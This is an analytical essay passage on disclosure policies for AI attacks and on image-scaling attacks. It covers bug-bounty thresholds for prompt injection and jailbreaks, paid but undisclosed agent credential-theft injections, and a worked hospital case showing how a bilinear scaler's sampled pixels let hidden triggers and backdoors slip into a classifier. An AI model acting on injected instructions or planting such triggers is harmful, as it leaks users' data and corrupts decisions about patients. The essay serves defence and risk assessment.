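OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. These include third-party text that makes a user's agent leak data or do something harmful, but only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. The web agents that Zhao and colleagues tested fell far below this threshold, acting on hidden instructions in at most 4% of trials. But if an attacker reached 100 users, with an independent 4% chance of success on each, the chance of at least one success would be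 about 98%. The threshold is convenient for sorting reports, but it is a poor measure of risk when attackers can easily make many attempts.

Anthropic (2026) directs vulnerability reports to its bug bounty on HackerOne. Its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably make a model break its rules whatever the request.

Companies sometimes pay for a report of a flaw without telling users about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes prompt injections that stole passwords and access keys through coding agents. Anthropic paid $100, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, so people running older versions had no warning. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company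 will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 if the flaw has been fixed and the report earned at least $10,000.

All these rules favour attacks with a visible victim. The first scaling attacks produced only wrong labels, which would seldom qualify without evidence of their consequences.

### Who answers for an unsafe default

Library maintainers do not appear to treat unsafe scaling defaults as vulnerabilities. The torchvision developers said they turned on anti-aliasing for consistency, while TensorFlow and OpenCV kept defaults that skip pixels. In 2017, maintainers had already declined to fix many bugs that only corrupted a program's output.

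Library developers have reasonable grounds for keeping a vulnerable scaler as the default. It works as documented, they cannot know whether an attacker supplies the images, and a new default would slightly change the inputs of every model that relies on the old one. But programmers who need the old behaviour could select it explicitly, while those who have never heard of scaling attacks have no reason to change the setting.

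Reporting the problem has also become harder in at least one case. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google has stopped accepting product-vulnerability reports in its reward programme for open-source software because invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The freeze probably covers TensorFlow, which is a Google project.

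Microsoft accepts reports about open-source components in Copilot, provided the researcher shows an effect on Copilot itself. In practice, this leaves responsibility with the developer who builds the component into a product, and who may never have checked how many pixels the image scaler reads.

### A worked decision for a hospital

Suppose patients send photos of moles to a hospital through an app. The hospital crops each photo to 2240×2240 pixels and shrinks it to 224×224 with OpenCV's bilinear method. A classifier then marks it "urgent" or "not urgent". The scaler averages the four central pixels of each 10×10 block and ignores the other 96.

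The obvious attacker is someone who wants an early appointment. That person could send a photograph of somebody else's melanoma, so a scaling attack is useful only if a nurse also looks at the pictures. The threat is more serious if the hospital later trains the classifier on patients' uploads, because a hidden picture could then affect other patients' results.

The weak scaler also harms honest patients. A dark 3×3-pixel dot misses the four sampled pixels in 84 of its 100 possible positions within a block, and the classifier receives no trace of it. Area scaling always preserves a trace, but if the dot is 100 brightness levels darker than the skin around it, the averaged pixel becomes at most 9 levels darker. If such dots matter for the diagnosis, the hospital needs a model with a larger input as well as a better scaler. With a 448×448-pixel input, the same dot could darken a pixel by up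 to 36 levels.

The hospital should begin with containment, because it can do this the same day. A nurse should look at every photograph marked "not urgent", with the exact shrunken copy beside the original. At 200 photographs a day and ten seconds each, this takes about half an hour.

The hospital should next switch to area scaling and shrink its original training images again with the new method. Staff should compare the old and new copies of each image and inspect those that differ most, then retrain the classifier on the new copies. Shrinking the images again removes most hidden triggers from the training copies, and retraining matches the model to its new inputs. Changing the scaler alone would not remove a backdoor the model has already learned. If the software belongs to a supplier who refuses to change it, the median filter is a reasonable stopgap.

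The hospital cannot rely on the 2020 results for area scaling, because an attack that produced a wrong label other than the target's counted as a failure. With only two labels, any wrong answer is the one the attacker wanted. Changing the four sampled pixels by 200 levels still shifts the average of the block by 8 levels, almost as much as the dark dot does. The hospital therefore has to run its own tests:

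1. **The scaling step.** Submit an image through the app that is white at the four sampled pixels of every block and black elsewhere. The old scaler returns pure white, and area scaling returns a brightness of about 10. Repeat the test with the pattern shifted by one pixel at a time, in case the app or the server shrinks the image at some earlier point.
2. **Ordinary accuracy.** Run the old and new systems on the same photographs with confirmed diagnoses, and count changes in both directions. If the new system catches 20 melanomas that the old one missed but misses 30 that the old one caught, the net loss of 10 hides most of the change.
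3. **Resistance to attack.** Try scaling attacks designed for area scaling, then a query-based attack on the whole system, and count every wrong answer.

If the hospital passes the first test, it can say that a few pixels no longer determine what the classifier receives, but an ordinary adversarial example may still work, so it cannot claim that the classifier resists manipulated photographs. To find out whether its earlier decisions were sound, it would have to run the stored originals through the new system. Even if 300 independent attempts at one attack all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), and that figure applies only to the attack tested.
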